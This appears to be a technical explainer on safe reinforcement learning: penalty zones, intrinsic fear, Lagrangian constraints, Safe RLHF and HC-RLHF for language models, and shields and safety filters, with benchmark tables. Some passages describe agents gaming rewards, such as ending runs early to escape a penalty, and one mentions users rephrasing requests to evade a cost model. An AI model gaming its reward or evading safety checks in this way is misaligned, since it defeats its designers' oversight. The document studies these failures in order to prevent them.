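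A designer can also change the best policy by accident. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that when runs end, the potential of the final state must not depend on the system's actions, and designers usually set it to zero. If a crash has a potential of −10 and ends the run, the system never gets those 10 points back, so the shaping term acts as an ordinary penalty for crashing.

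### Barrier terms that depend on speed

A zone based only on position gives the same penalty to a robot standing next to a wall as to one racing towards it from the same spot. Barrier terms, which engineers derive from the control barrier functions used in safety filters, can take speed into account. They limit the robot's speed towards the boundary to α × h, where h is a function that is zero at the boundary and grows with distance from it. If h is the distance in metres and α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 5 metres per second from 5 metres away, but only 1 metre per second from 1 metre away. The barrier term subtracts from the reward any amount by which a proposed movement exceeds this limit.

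In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) combined a barrier term with a filter that corrected unsafe movements during training. They then removed the filter and tested the policies in 1,000 random layouts of a simple navigation task.

| Safeguard during training | Runs that reached the goal without a filter |
|---|---|
| Barrier term and filter | 92.7% |
| Barrier term only | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 38.7% |
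| Neither | 51.4% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the barrier term. Policies trained with only the filter had never had to avoid obstacles by themselves, and they did worse than policies trained with no safeguard. Combining the filter with the barrier term had a clearer advantage over the barrier term alone when random disturbances affected the movements (91.7% against 87.6%).

The comparison may overstate the benefit of the barrier term, because the penalty for a collision was only 1 point, while progress towards the goal earned up to 20 points per step. A larger collision penalty might have narrowed the gap. Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with both safeguards. Without a filter, it walked around obstacles even when its operator's commands would have led to a collision.

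*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) classifies barrier terms in the reward as soft safety, meaning the policy can still break the rule. The results also depend heavily on the term's weight, and the policy may become too cautious.

### Learning where danger begins

Potential fields and barrier terms require the designer to specify how far each state is from danger. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) introduced *intrinsic fear*, a method in which the designer only has to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened, and the system learns which states are close to one.

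The method addresses a problem with deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the value of each action and usually learn from a store of recent experience. Once a DQN avoids a danger, examples of it gradually drop out of the store. Further training can then distort the network's estimates for those dangerous states until the system returns to them. In policy-gradient training, the push against an unsafe action fades as the action becomes rare, but a DQN also loses what it had learned about the danger. A larger penalty does not solve this, because the penalised examples still drop out of the store.

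Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a game called Adventure Seeker. A player on a hill moves left or right, with some random noise, and earns more reward the further right it stands. The run ends if it falls off either end. A DQN soon learned to turn back in time, but with more training it began always moving right and periodically fell off.

Intrinsic fear adds a second network, the fear model, and works as follows:

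1. After a catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last k states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that run into a safe buffer. The number k is the fear radius.
2. The fear model learns to predict whether a catastrophe will follow within k steps. Half of its training examples come from each buffer.
3. When the DQN updates its value for an action, the algorithm subtracts λ × F from the target. F is the fear model's output for the next state, between 0 and 1, and λ is a weight called the fear factor.
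4. The fear factor rises gradually from zero, which makes training more stable when the radius is large.

The danger buffer never discards anything, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. The fear model therefore keeps training on dangerous states that the policy no longer visits.

| Task | Fear radius | Result compared with an ordinary DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | 5 steps | Stopped dying within 14 runs, while the DQN kept dying |
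| Cart-Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 20 steps | Far better, while the DQN settled at a constant failure rate |
| Seaquest | 5 steps | Higher score, similar number of lives lost |
| Asteroids | 5 steps | Higher score, fewer lives lost |
| Freeway | 5 steps | Learned to cross the road, while the DQN never scored |

Lipton and colleagues also tried showing the DQN its past catastrophes more often, without a fear model, but this did not help. The Seaquest result shows that a fear penalty can raise the score without making failures rarer.

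They also proved a limit on how much reward the agent can lose because of the penalty, though not on the number of catastrophes. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy for the original task spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone. The best policy under the fear penalty then loses at most λ × ε in average reward per step, where λ is the fear factor. With the factor of 0.5 from the Atari games and an ε of 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. For the same ε, the factor of 40 from Adventure Seeker raises the limit to 0.4, a large part of the possible reward.

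### How wide the zone has to be

Suppose a robot has to begin stopping at least 8 steps before it would hit a wall. A fear radius of 5 covers only states in which the collision is already certain. The penalty still lowers the value of earlier states, but only as an extra penalty for the collision itself, so it adds no safety margin. The states 6 and 7 steps before the collision are also wrongly put in the safe buffer, although the robot can no longer stop in time. With a radius of 12, the robot enters the penalised zone 4 steps before it has to begin stopping.

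Lipton and colleagues saw this in Cart-Pole when they first tried a short radius. In the failed training runs, the fear model gave a warning for exactly the last five moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late to save the pole. In the more successful runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5. They suspect that these intermediate values give the DQN more to learn from.

The necessary radius changes with speed. The table shows a 15-step zone for the car from the earlier example, which slows by 8 metres per second each second when braking and makes ten decisions per second.

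| Speed | Zone begins | Stopping distance | Steps left to start braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m before impact | 6 m | 8 |
| 20 m/s | 30 m before impact | 25 m | 2 |
| 30 m/s | 45 m before impact | 56 m | None |

The designer should therefore set the radius for the highest speed the system will reach, and add room for noise and slow reactions. The designer has to count steps back from the crash along the path the car actually took. At 20 metres per second, the car takes 25 steps to brake to a halt, but its last chance to start braking comes about 12 steps before impact, because without braking it covers the same distance in half the time.

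### Learning danger from examples

The intrinsic fear results are early and come from small games, and the system has to experience catastrophes before it can learn to avoid them. In *fear conditioning*, a person provides the examples instead. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, trained a network on 38 short image sequences that approached a danger and 38 that did not. The system then received a penalty whenever its last few images resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough.

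The test used a simulated street scene, where stepping off the pavement ended the run without any penalty. Runs could last up to 150 steps, and a standard algorithm averaged 115. Fear conditioning adds a penalty when a situation is similar enough to danger to pass a set threshold, so a low threshold also penalises situations that only vaguely resemble danger. With fear conditioning, runs averaged 129 steps at a low threshold (0.25), 135 at a middle one (0.60) and 108 at a high one (0.95), with a spread of about 7 to 11 steps around each average.

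The agents were modestly safer but almost never reached their goal. Their average task reward was about 0.001 or less, compared with 0.77 for an earlier method that relied on a known optimal policy. The experiment supports the idea that a system can learn some avoidance without first experiencing the danger, but it doesn't show that the system can still complete a task.

### Signs that the zone is wrong

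If the penalty zone is too narrow, the warning comes only in the last few steps before failure, and failures continue. A designer can check how often the system enters the zone and leaves it without failing. If it almost never leaves safely, failure is probably already unavoidable in most of the zone, and a larger penalty will not help.

When the zone is too wide, the system takes long detours, stands still or never reaches goals near the boundary. An overly wide zone can also cause failures. Suppose each step in the zone carries a penalty of 0.1 and a crash carries a penalty of 5. A system that expects to spend another 100 steps in the zone would receive a total penalty of 10, so it does better to crash at once. Sanchez and colleagues saw a similar effect with an older method that compared single images and always gave at least a small penalty. Average run length fell to 61 steps, because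 ending the run also ended the penalty. If failures rise when the designer increases the zone penalty, the system may be ending runs early to escape it.

Mislabelled zones show up as high fear scores in states from which the system usually recovers, or low scores just before failures. One cause is random exploration, since a single bad move can put several harmless states into the danger buffer. The scores also overstate the probability of danger when dangerous states are rare, because the fear model trains on equal numbers of safe and dangerous examples. If only 1% of the states the system visits are dangerous, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of about 1%, and a score of 0.9 to about 8%. A designer who reads the scores as probabilities may set the fear factor wrongly.

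## Setting a limit on unsafe behaviour with constrained training

With penalties and warning zones, the designer chooses a weight and learns the resulting failure rate only after training. In constrained training, the designer instead sets a limit on unsafe behaviour, and the algorithm adjusts the weight until the policy meets it. The trained policy usually behaves unsafely about as much as the limit allows, so a designer who wants a safety margin has to build it into the limit.

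### Return and cost

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which specifies the states, the actions, the rewards and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, the cost, which measures unsafe behaviour, and a limit d. The task is then to

maximise the expected return, subject to an expected total cost of at most d

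The limit has the same unit as the cost. If a run costs 1 when it ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of failure, and a limit of 0.02 allows two failures in 100 runs. If every step in contact with an obstacle costs 1, the limit is a number of such steps. Many definitions discount costs the same way as rewards, which can hide late failures.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for keeping cost separate from reward because safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. For the same reason, constrained training has no built-in safety margin. A policy that fails in 0.1% of runs and one that fails in 2% both satisfy a limit of 2%, so training favours whichever earns more reward.

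### How the multiplier finds the penalty

The most common way to solve the constrained problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called the multiplier:

return − λ × (cost − d)

Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average return and average cost.
2. Update the policy to increase return − λ × cost, as in ordinary training with a penalty.
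3. Add η × (average cost − d) to λ, where η is a step size, and set λ to zero if the result is negative.

λ rises while the policy's cost is above the limit, so each unit of cost subtracts more from the return, and λ falls while the cost is below the limit.

Suppose a robot can follow a safe policy, which has a return of 6 and never fails, or a fast policy, which has a return of 10 and fails in 10% of runs. The limit on the failure rate is 2%. If the robot uses the fast policy in a share p of its runs, its expected return is 6 + 4p and its expected failure rate is 0.10p. The return rises with p, so the best choice is the largest p that the limit allows, which is 20%. The expected return is then 6.8, and the expected failure rate is exactly 2%.

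The multiplier settles at 40, which is the 4 that the fast policy adds to the return divided by the 0.10 it adds to the cost. At this weight both policies score 6, and so does every mixture of the two, as with a fixed penalty exactly at its threshold. The multiplier is also the rate at which the limit trades return for safety, so raising the limit by 0.01 would increase the return by 40 × 0.01, or 0.4.

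In general, the multiplier times the slack is zero at the optimum. If the limit restricts the policy, the multiplier is above zero and there is no slack. With a limit of 15%, the robot would always use the fast policy, and the slack would be 5 percentage points. But the multiplier would be zero, so nothing in training would preserve that slack if a riskier policy with a higher reward became available. The method does not actively maintain a margin below the limit in either case.

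The mixture also makes it risky to switch off randomness after training. With a limit of 6%, the robot uses the fast policy in 60% of runs. If engineers deploy a version that always makes the most probable choice, it always uses the fast policy and fails in 10% of runs.

### How to buy slack

The simplest way to get slack is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. If the robot trains with a limit of 1%, it uses the fast policy in 10% of runs and gets a return of 6.4. That is 0.4 less than it would get by training with the real limit, in exchange for one percentage point of slack.

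A logarithmic barrier is an alternative that replaces the multiplier with an extra term in the objective:

return + (1/t) × log(slack)

The logarithm falls without bound as the slack approaches zero, and t determines how close to the limit the policy gets. The best slack is 1/(t × λ), where λ is the multiplier from the original problem. If t is 20 and λ is 40, the best slack is 0.00125. The formula also shows that the barrier leaves the least slack where taking risks increases reward the most, which is a weakness.

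| Training objective | Share of fast runs | Return | Slack below 2% | Failure rate of the fast policy at which the mixture breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 2% | 20% | 6.80 | 0 | Anything above 10% |
| Barrier with t = 20 | 18.75% | 6.75 | 0.125 points | 10.7% |
| Limit of 1% | 10% | 6.40 | 1 point | 20% |

The last column shows how much protection the slack gives if conditions get worse after training. With the stricter limit, the fast policy's failure rate can double before the robot exceeds 2%. The barrier's slack is too small to confirm in an ordinary test of 1,000 runs, where a failure rate of 2% has a standard error of about 0.44 points, over three times the slack. Confirming it with a margin of two standard errors would take about 47,000 runs. With t = 2.5, the barrier would give the same slack and return as the stricter limit.

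The barrier starts to penalise the policy before it reaches the limit. With a t of 20, the effective penalty weight is 5 when the slack is one percentage point and 500 when it is a hundredth of a point. But the logarithm is undefined when the slack is negative, so training has to start from a policy that already meets the limit, and a few unlucky runs can still push the measured cost past the limit. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists both barrier functions and Lagrangian methods among those that encourage a policy to respect a limit but do not guarantee it.

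With either method, the robot takes the same risks less often, but the fast policy stays no further from danger, so the slack is not a distance margin.

### What the limit applies to

A limit on average cost barely constrains the cost of any single run. Suppose two delivery robots each make 100 runs, and every step in contact with an obstacle costs 1. Robot A touches an obstacle for one step in every run. Robot B has 99 clean runs and one with 100 steps of contact. Both average a cost of 1 per run, so they meet the same limits.

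| Limit on | Quantity to keep low | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average | Mean cost per run | 1 | 1 |
| The probability of failure | Share of runs with a cost above 25 | 0% | 1% |
| The worst tail | Mean cost of the worst 5% of runs | 1 | 20 |
| Every state | Highest cost at any single step | 1 | 1 |

A limit on the average does not distinguish the two robots. A limit on the probability of failure does, but it doesn't account for how far a bad run exceeds the threshold. A limit on the average over the worst runs (conditional value at risk) also reflects how severe those runs are. All three limits still allow an occasional disaster. In the earlier example, the robot meets its 2% limit overall, but each run with the fast policy has a 10% chance of failure.

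A limit protects each individual run only if it holds at every state and applies to the cost that actually occurs. Ray and colleagues also list a limit on the expected cost of the action in each state, which still allows failures if it is set above zero. The right kind of limit depends on the harm. According to Su and colleagues, some power lines can briefly exceed their limits as long as the long-term average is acceptable, but most constraints in a power grid have to hold at every instant.

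Limiting the average cost to exactly zero has the same effect as setting that limit at every state, because costs cannot be negative and so cannot cancel out. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses this equivalence to apply standard constrained algorithms to catastrophic failures. With a limit of zero, the cost can never be below the limit, so the multiplier λ can only rise, and the result depends heavily on its starting value. If λ starts too low, the policy stays unsafe for a long time, and if it starts too high, the policy stays too cautious.

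### Oscillation around the limit

The multiplier responds to past violations, so it tends to lag behind the policy. Suppose the robot from the earlier example always uses whichever policy scores better at the current λ, which starts at zero and has a step size of 10. While the robot uses the fast policy, λ rises by 10 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.8 per update, so it takes about 50 updates to reach 40, and the robot fails at five times the permitted rate until then. After that, the robot alternates between roughly one update with the fast policy and four with the safe one. Its average failure rate over this cycle is 2%, but if training stops while it is using the fast policy, the designer gets a policy that fails in 10% of runs.

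Neural networks change more gradually, which can make each swing longer. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports oscillations, or violations that took a long time to settle, in most of the tasks tested. Its proposed remedy, borrowed from industrial controllers, adds a term proportional to the current violation, so the penalty reacts immediately rather than only after violations accumulate. This damped the oscillations and gave better combinations of reward and safety.

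*CSPO* also adds a correction whenever the policy breaks the limit. The correction is stronger where changing the policy has little effect on cost, and weaker where the same change could overshoot. It disappears once the policy is back within the limit, so it doesn't change the solutions of the original problem. The method is meant to return the policy to the limit sooner, but it adds no safety margin below the limit.

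### Benchmark results

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is the main alternative to the Lagrangian method. At each update, it estimates how return and cost will change and looks for the small step that most improves return while keeping cost within the limit. If no such step exists, the update only reduces cost.

Ray and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two approaches in 2019 on Safety Gym, a set of 18 tasks in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among obstacles. The layout changed in every run. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run. They combined the Lagrangian method with two standard policy-gradient algorithms, PPO and TRPO. The table gives the results relative to PPO without a limit.

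| Method | Return | Amount above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

CPO kept most of the return but exceeded the limit in nearly every task, which Ray and colleagues attribute to errors in its estimates. The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost two thirds or more of the return.

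Later results make this ranking less certain. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark with more robots and tasks. In its 20 navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's final policies met the limit in 14, and those of TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO in 8 each. In six tasks with a speed limit, CPO complied in all six, PPO-Lagrangian in five and TRPO-Lagrangian in four. During training, PPO-Lagrangian spent more time than CPO both far above and far below the limit. Adding the industrial-style controller to the Lagrangian method reduced the time far above it, but the final policies met the limit in only 9 of the 20 navigation tasks.

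With a limit of zero, an agent can either stay safe or get something done, but not both. Wagner and colleagues measured how many runs had no violations, and the average return when every run with a violation counts as zero. The table shows an easier task, in which a car drives in circles, and a harder one, in which a simple robot moves to a series of goals.

| Method | Circle: clean runs | Circle: return | Goals: clean runs | Goals: return |
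|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% | 7.5 | 47% | 1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% | 11 | 79% | 0.09 |
| CPO | 99% | 0.96 | 86% | −1.3 |
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 68% | 1.6 |

CPO was the safest of the established methods here, but it achieved almost nothing. Wagner and colleagues propose SB-TRPO, which requires each update to achieve only 75% of the largest possible reduction in cost and uses the remaining freedom to raise the return. SB-TRPO did better on the circle task, but about a third of its runs on the harder task still included a violation.

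Wagner and colleagues also raised the limit for the established methods from 0 to 15. On the easier tasks, the policies became much less safe, in line with the new limit. The theory predicts that training will use up a limit when doing so increases reward, and here it did so even though the policies earned little extra reward.

Training can also fail under a small positive limit. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PPO-Lagrangian failed to converge in two simple environments with a limit of 0.5, probably because the multiplier adjusted too slowly. CPO learned the best policy in both and stayed roughly within the limit.

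### Safe RLHF

Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A single score mixes helpfulness with safety, so a very helpful answer to a dangerous question may still get a high score.

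*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates helpfulness from harmlessness. Annotators rank answers once for each quality and also label each answer as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings are used to train a reward model, while the harmlessness rankings and safety labels are used to train a cost model. Rankings alone determine only differences in cost, since adding 5 to the cost of every answer would leave every ranking the same. The safety labels set the zero point, because the cost model is trained to give unsafe answers a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost.

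Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce and required it only of the average:

average cost + d ≤ 0

A positive d tightens the limit, so a d of 1 requires an average cost of −1 or lower. A multiplier enforces the limit during training. It falls once the model meets the limit, which is intended to keep the model from becoming needlessly cautious.

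The negative costs let very harmless answers offset harmful ones, a problem the robot benchmarks do not have. If 90 answers have a cost of −2 and 10 have a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, so the model meets a limit of zero even though a tenth of its answers are harmful. Counting negative costs as zero would raise the average to 1, which exceeds the limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which an answer is safe only if its own cost is at most zero.

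In practice, Safe RLHF still made harmful answers much rarer. After Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of it to Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, human annotators judged 2.45% of its answers to the test prompts harmful, down from 53.08%. The limit may not account for the whole drop, because from the second round on they also added prompts that had made the previous version give harmful answers. They compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights, none of which gave as good a combination of helpfulness and harmlessness.

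The slack is only as reliable as the cost model. On test data, the cost models from the second and third rounds correctly classified about 85% of answers as safe or unsafe. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also points to the memory and computing needed to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of the adjustable multiplier.

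### Upper confidence bounds on cost

Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from a sample of answers, so a model can appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guard against this with a method called HC-RLHF. It trains with a deliberately pessimistic limit:

average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ limit

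The algorithm then tests the trained model on held-out prompts. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost and returns no model if this bound exceeds the limit.

The factor K grows with the required confidence and shrinks with the number of samples. Suppose the costs have a standard deviation of 5, the limit is zero and the required confidence is 90%. With 4,000 test prompts, the model passes if its measured average cost is below about −0.10. With 100 prompts, the average has to be below about −0.64. The training limit is much stricter. With the batches of 64 answers and 4,000 test prompts that Chittepu and colleagues recommend, the average during training has to be below about −3.4. HC-RLHF therefore creates slack in units of cost, but the amount depends on sample sizes, not on how much harm the designer fears.

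In 30 trials with a small model and an allowed failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. This is only just enough evidence that its failure rate is below 10%, since a method that failed 10% of the time would still pass all 30 trials about 4% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues also trained a larger model with each method, once at each of five limits from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the HC-RLHF model's answers more harmless than the Safe RLHF model's on 46 of 100 prompts and less harmless on 29.

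The guarantee covers only the average cost, as the cost model measures it, on prompts like those in training. Chittepu and colleagues note that the guarantee can weaken when users rephrase their requests to avoid detection. They also left out the part of Safe RLHF's training that uses the safe and unsafe labels, so a cost of zero in their model does not necessarily mark the boundary between harmless and harmful answers.

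A 2026 follow-up called RAD, by a team that again included Chittepu, addresses the reliance on averages. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which makes it harder for many very harmless answers to offset a few very harmful ones.

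## Blocking unsafe actions with shields and safety filters

A policy can keep unsafe behaviour below a set average and still take an action that makes a crash unavoidable. Shields and safety filters check each action before the system carries it out, so they can keep the system away from a danger even if the policy has learned nothing about that danger. Engineers usually use the term "safety filter" when actions are continuous, such as setting a steering angle. The filter typically changes an unsafe action only as much as needed to make it safe.

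### How a shield works

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a tool that builds shields for common reinforcement learning software. Their shields have four parts:

1. A model of the danger. The designer describes the states that matter for safety, the possible actions and the probability of each outcome. The model can leave out the rewards and anything else that does not affect safety.
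2. A risk for each action. The tool calculates how likely the system is ever to reach an unsafe state if it takes this action now and the safest available actions from then on.
3. A threshold. The shield allows an action only if its risk is no higher than a number the designer has chosen.
4. A fallback. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

A system that starts inside the viability kernel stays there if the threshold is zero and the model is accurate. The shield can either remove unsafe actions from the policy's options or replace an unsafe action after the policy chooses it. Replacement works with any training algorithm, but it can distort what the policy learns.

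Calculating the risk of every action in every state in advance takes too long for large problems. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) instead calculate risks while the system is running, and only for states it could soon reach. They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, where the shield calculated the risks at the next crossing before the snake got there. Looking up to 17 steps ahead never took more than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. If a collision becomes unavoidable 20 steps before it happens, a shield that looks only 15 steps ahead will detect this too late.

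The threshold can also be relative to the safest action. One version blocks any action more than twice as risky as the safest one. This rule always leaves at least one action available, so it needs no fallback, but it allows an action with a 40% risk when the safest action has a 20% risk.

### How the threshold sets the distance

Pranger and Könighofer tested their shields on a simulated robot that had to cross a grid of slippery tiles next to lava. The robot had a 10% chance of slipping north or south, depending on which way the tile tilted. They trained it with shields set to risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and without a shield. With either shield, the robot earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. Without one, it learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training.

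The threshold also determined how close to the lava the robot could go. A simplified grid shows why. Suppose the robot walks alongside the lava, and at every step it has a 10% chance of slipping one tile towards it instead of moving as intended. The safest thing it can do is to walk directly away, which also fails 10% of the time. From a distance of d tiles, its chance of ever ending up in the lava is then (1/9)^d. The risk of one more step alongside the lava is

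0.9 × (1/9)^d + 0.1 × (1/9)^(d − 1) = 1.8 × (1/9)^d

| Threshold | Closest path the shield allows | Risk of one step along it | Chance of falling in during 100 such steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 tiles away | 2.2% | 63% |
| 1% | 3 tiles away | 0.25% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 4 tiles away | 0.027% | 1.2% |

Each tile of distance divides the risk by nine, so a threshold ten times stricter moves the robot about one tile further away. This distance depends on the slips in the shield's model. If the model contains no slips, the shield allows the robot to walk right beside the lava at any threshold, just as a walker that never slips follows the cliff edge however large the penalty for falling.

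The last column shows that the threshold limits the risk of each action, and small risks add up over a run. A designer who can accept one failure in 100 runs therefore needs a threshold well below 1%.

### Control barrier functions

Safety filters for continuous actions often use control barrier functions, like the barrier terms in a reward. The function h is again zero at the boundary of the safe region, and it is negative outside. At each step, the filter requires

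h(next) ≥ (1 − a) × h(now)

where a is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose h is the distance to a wall in metres and a is 0.2. From 1 metre away, the robot may move to 0.8 metres, then to 0.64 and then to 0.51. The distance shrinks by at most a fifth per step, so it never reaches zero. If the policy proposes to move half a metre towards the wall from 1 metre away, the filter shortens the movement to 20 centimetres.

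This rule slows the robot's approach to the wall but does not push the robot away. A robot 1 centimetre from the wall can stay there forever, because standing still leaves h unchanged. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* that such a condition limits only how fast a system approaches the boundary, so a small disturbance can push it across.

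A designer can make the filter push the robot away before it touches the wall by moving the boundary inwards. To keep the robot 30 centimetres from the wall, the filter applies the same rule to the distance in metres minus 0.3. At 20 centimetres from the wall, this quantity is −0.1 and has to rise to at least −0.08, so the robot must move back to 22 centimetres or more.

The buffer's size should depend on how wrong the model can be. If each step can bring the robot up to e metres closer than the filter predicted, the robot can end up as far as e/a metres past the boundary. With errors of up to 1 centimetre per step and an a of 0.2, that is 5 centimetres. A smaller a makes the robot approach the boundary more slowly, but it also lets the robot return more slowly after crossing it, so errors can accumulate and the buffer has to be larger.

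For a fast car, even full braking may not be enough to satisfy a rule based on distance alone. A better h is the gap to the pedestrian minus the stopping distance. This difference is zero at the edge of the viability kernel.

### What a policy learns behind a shield

So far, the shield has kept the agent away from unsafe behaviour. If the shield can fail or someone might remove it, it matters whether the policy itself learns to keep away. Könighofer and colleagues tested this in a game between two snakes, where the agent's snake earned 100 points for winning and lost 100 for losing. It could win by eating all its apples first or by taking risks to cut off the other snake.

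The experiment compared four snakes, one trained without a shield and three trained with one. For two of the three, the shield blocked any move with a collision risk above 1%. For the third, it blocked only moves with a risk above 50%. Two of the shielded snakes also lost 100 points for every move the shield blocked. After training, each snake played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

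| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield and penalty for blocked moves | 776 | 919 |
| Loose shield and penalty for blocked moves | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four snakes did about equally well and never lost by colliding. Without it, the snake that had trained unshielded was clearly the best. The navigation policies that Yang and colleagues trained with only a filter also did poorly without it.

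The likely cause is that a shielded snake never collides in training, so nothing lowers the value it assigns to dangerous moves. When the shield is removed, the snake may rate some of those moves as the best available. The penalty for blocked moves corrected only part of this. Könighofer and colleagues tentatively suggest that the danger is harder to learn from the penalty than from an actual crash, because the penalty applies to a move that might cause a collision several steps later. A shielded snake also gets little practice at escaping situations the shield keeps it out of.

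### Penalties for corrections

Filters that correct continuous actions create a related problem, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) calls action aliasing. Suppose a filter limits a robot to 1 metre per second. The robot moves at 1 metre per second and receives the same reward whether the policy proposes 1.5 or 5, so training does not steer the policy towards the less dangerous proposal. The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction.

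Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested this on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. The filter predicted the drone's path 20 steps ahead and made the smallest correction that kept the drone within limits on position, speed and tilt. The penalty was a weight times the square of the correction. A perfect flight would have scored 250.

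| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

At the two lower weights, the policy could hardly follow the route without the filter, while at the two higher weights it scored the same with or without it, although results without the filter varied widely at a weight of 10. But the score measured only how closely the drone followed the route. Without the filter, every policy still broke the limits, though less often as the penalty increased.

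A penalty on the squared correction shrinks to zero at the edge of what the filter allows, so it can teach a policy to stay within that edge but not to keep a distance from it. To get a margin this way, the designer has to train with a stricter filter than the real limits require.

### Withdrawing the shield gradually

Another option is to remove the shield partway through training. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tried this in six grid tasks in which a simulated robot could see only part of its situation. In one version, they switched the shield off after 1,000 of the 5,000 training runs. In another, they applied it from that point with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of safety violations across the six tasks.

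| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Withdrawn gradually | 27 | 5 |

As the shield fades, the policy occasionally takes a forbidden action and receives the negative reward for it. The shield still prevents most failures, so the policy keeps reaching the goal and learning the task.

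Even switching the shield off suddenly led to fewer violations than training without one, whereas in Snake, training with a shield made the policy worse when it ran without one. One reason may be that Carr and colleagues' policies trained for another 4,000 runs after the switch-off, while the Snake policies stopped learning once their shield was removed. The grid tasks were also very hard to learn without a shield. In one maze, a robot moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached the exit after about 47 steps with one.

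Gradual withdrawal still involves an average of 27 failures in these tasks. That is acceptable in a simulator but probably not for a robot working near people.

### Leaving the filter on

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reply that a policy's dependence on its filter is not a problem if the filter stays on, because only the combination of policy and filter then has to be safe. Their drone never broke its limits in tests with the filter. Policies trained with the filter and a penalty weight of 1 also scored 7% higher under the filter than policies trained without a filter or a penalty.

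A common objection is that a permanent filter must reduce performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not, under these conditions:

- The filter is perfect, which means that it changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the viability kernel.
- Every training run starts inside the kernel.
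- The environment and the rewards follow the same rules throughout, and the rewards are bounded.
- The same filter operates in training and in use.

In outline, the proof is that a policy combined with a perfect filter never fails, so its return cannot exceed that of the best safe policy. The best safe policy proposes only actions that the filter leaves unchanged, so its return is the same with or without the filter. The highest possible return in the filtered environment therefore equals the return of the best safe policy, and an algorithm that finds the best policy in that environment has also found the best safe behaviour.

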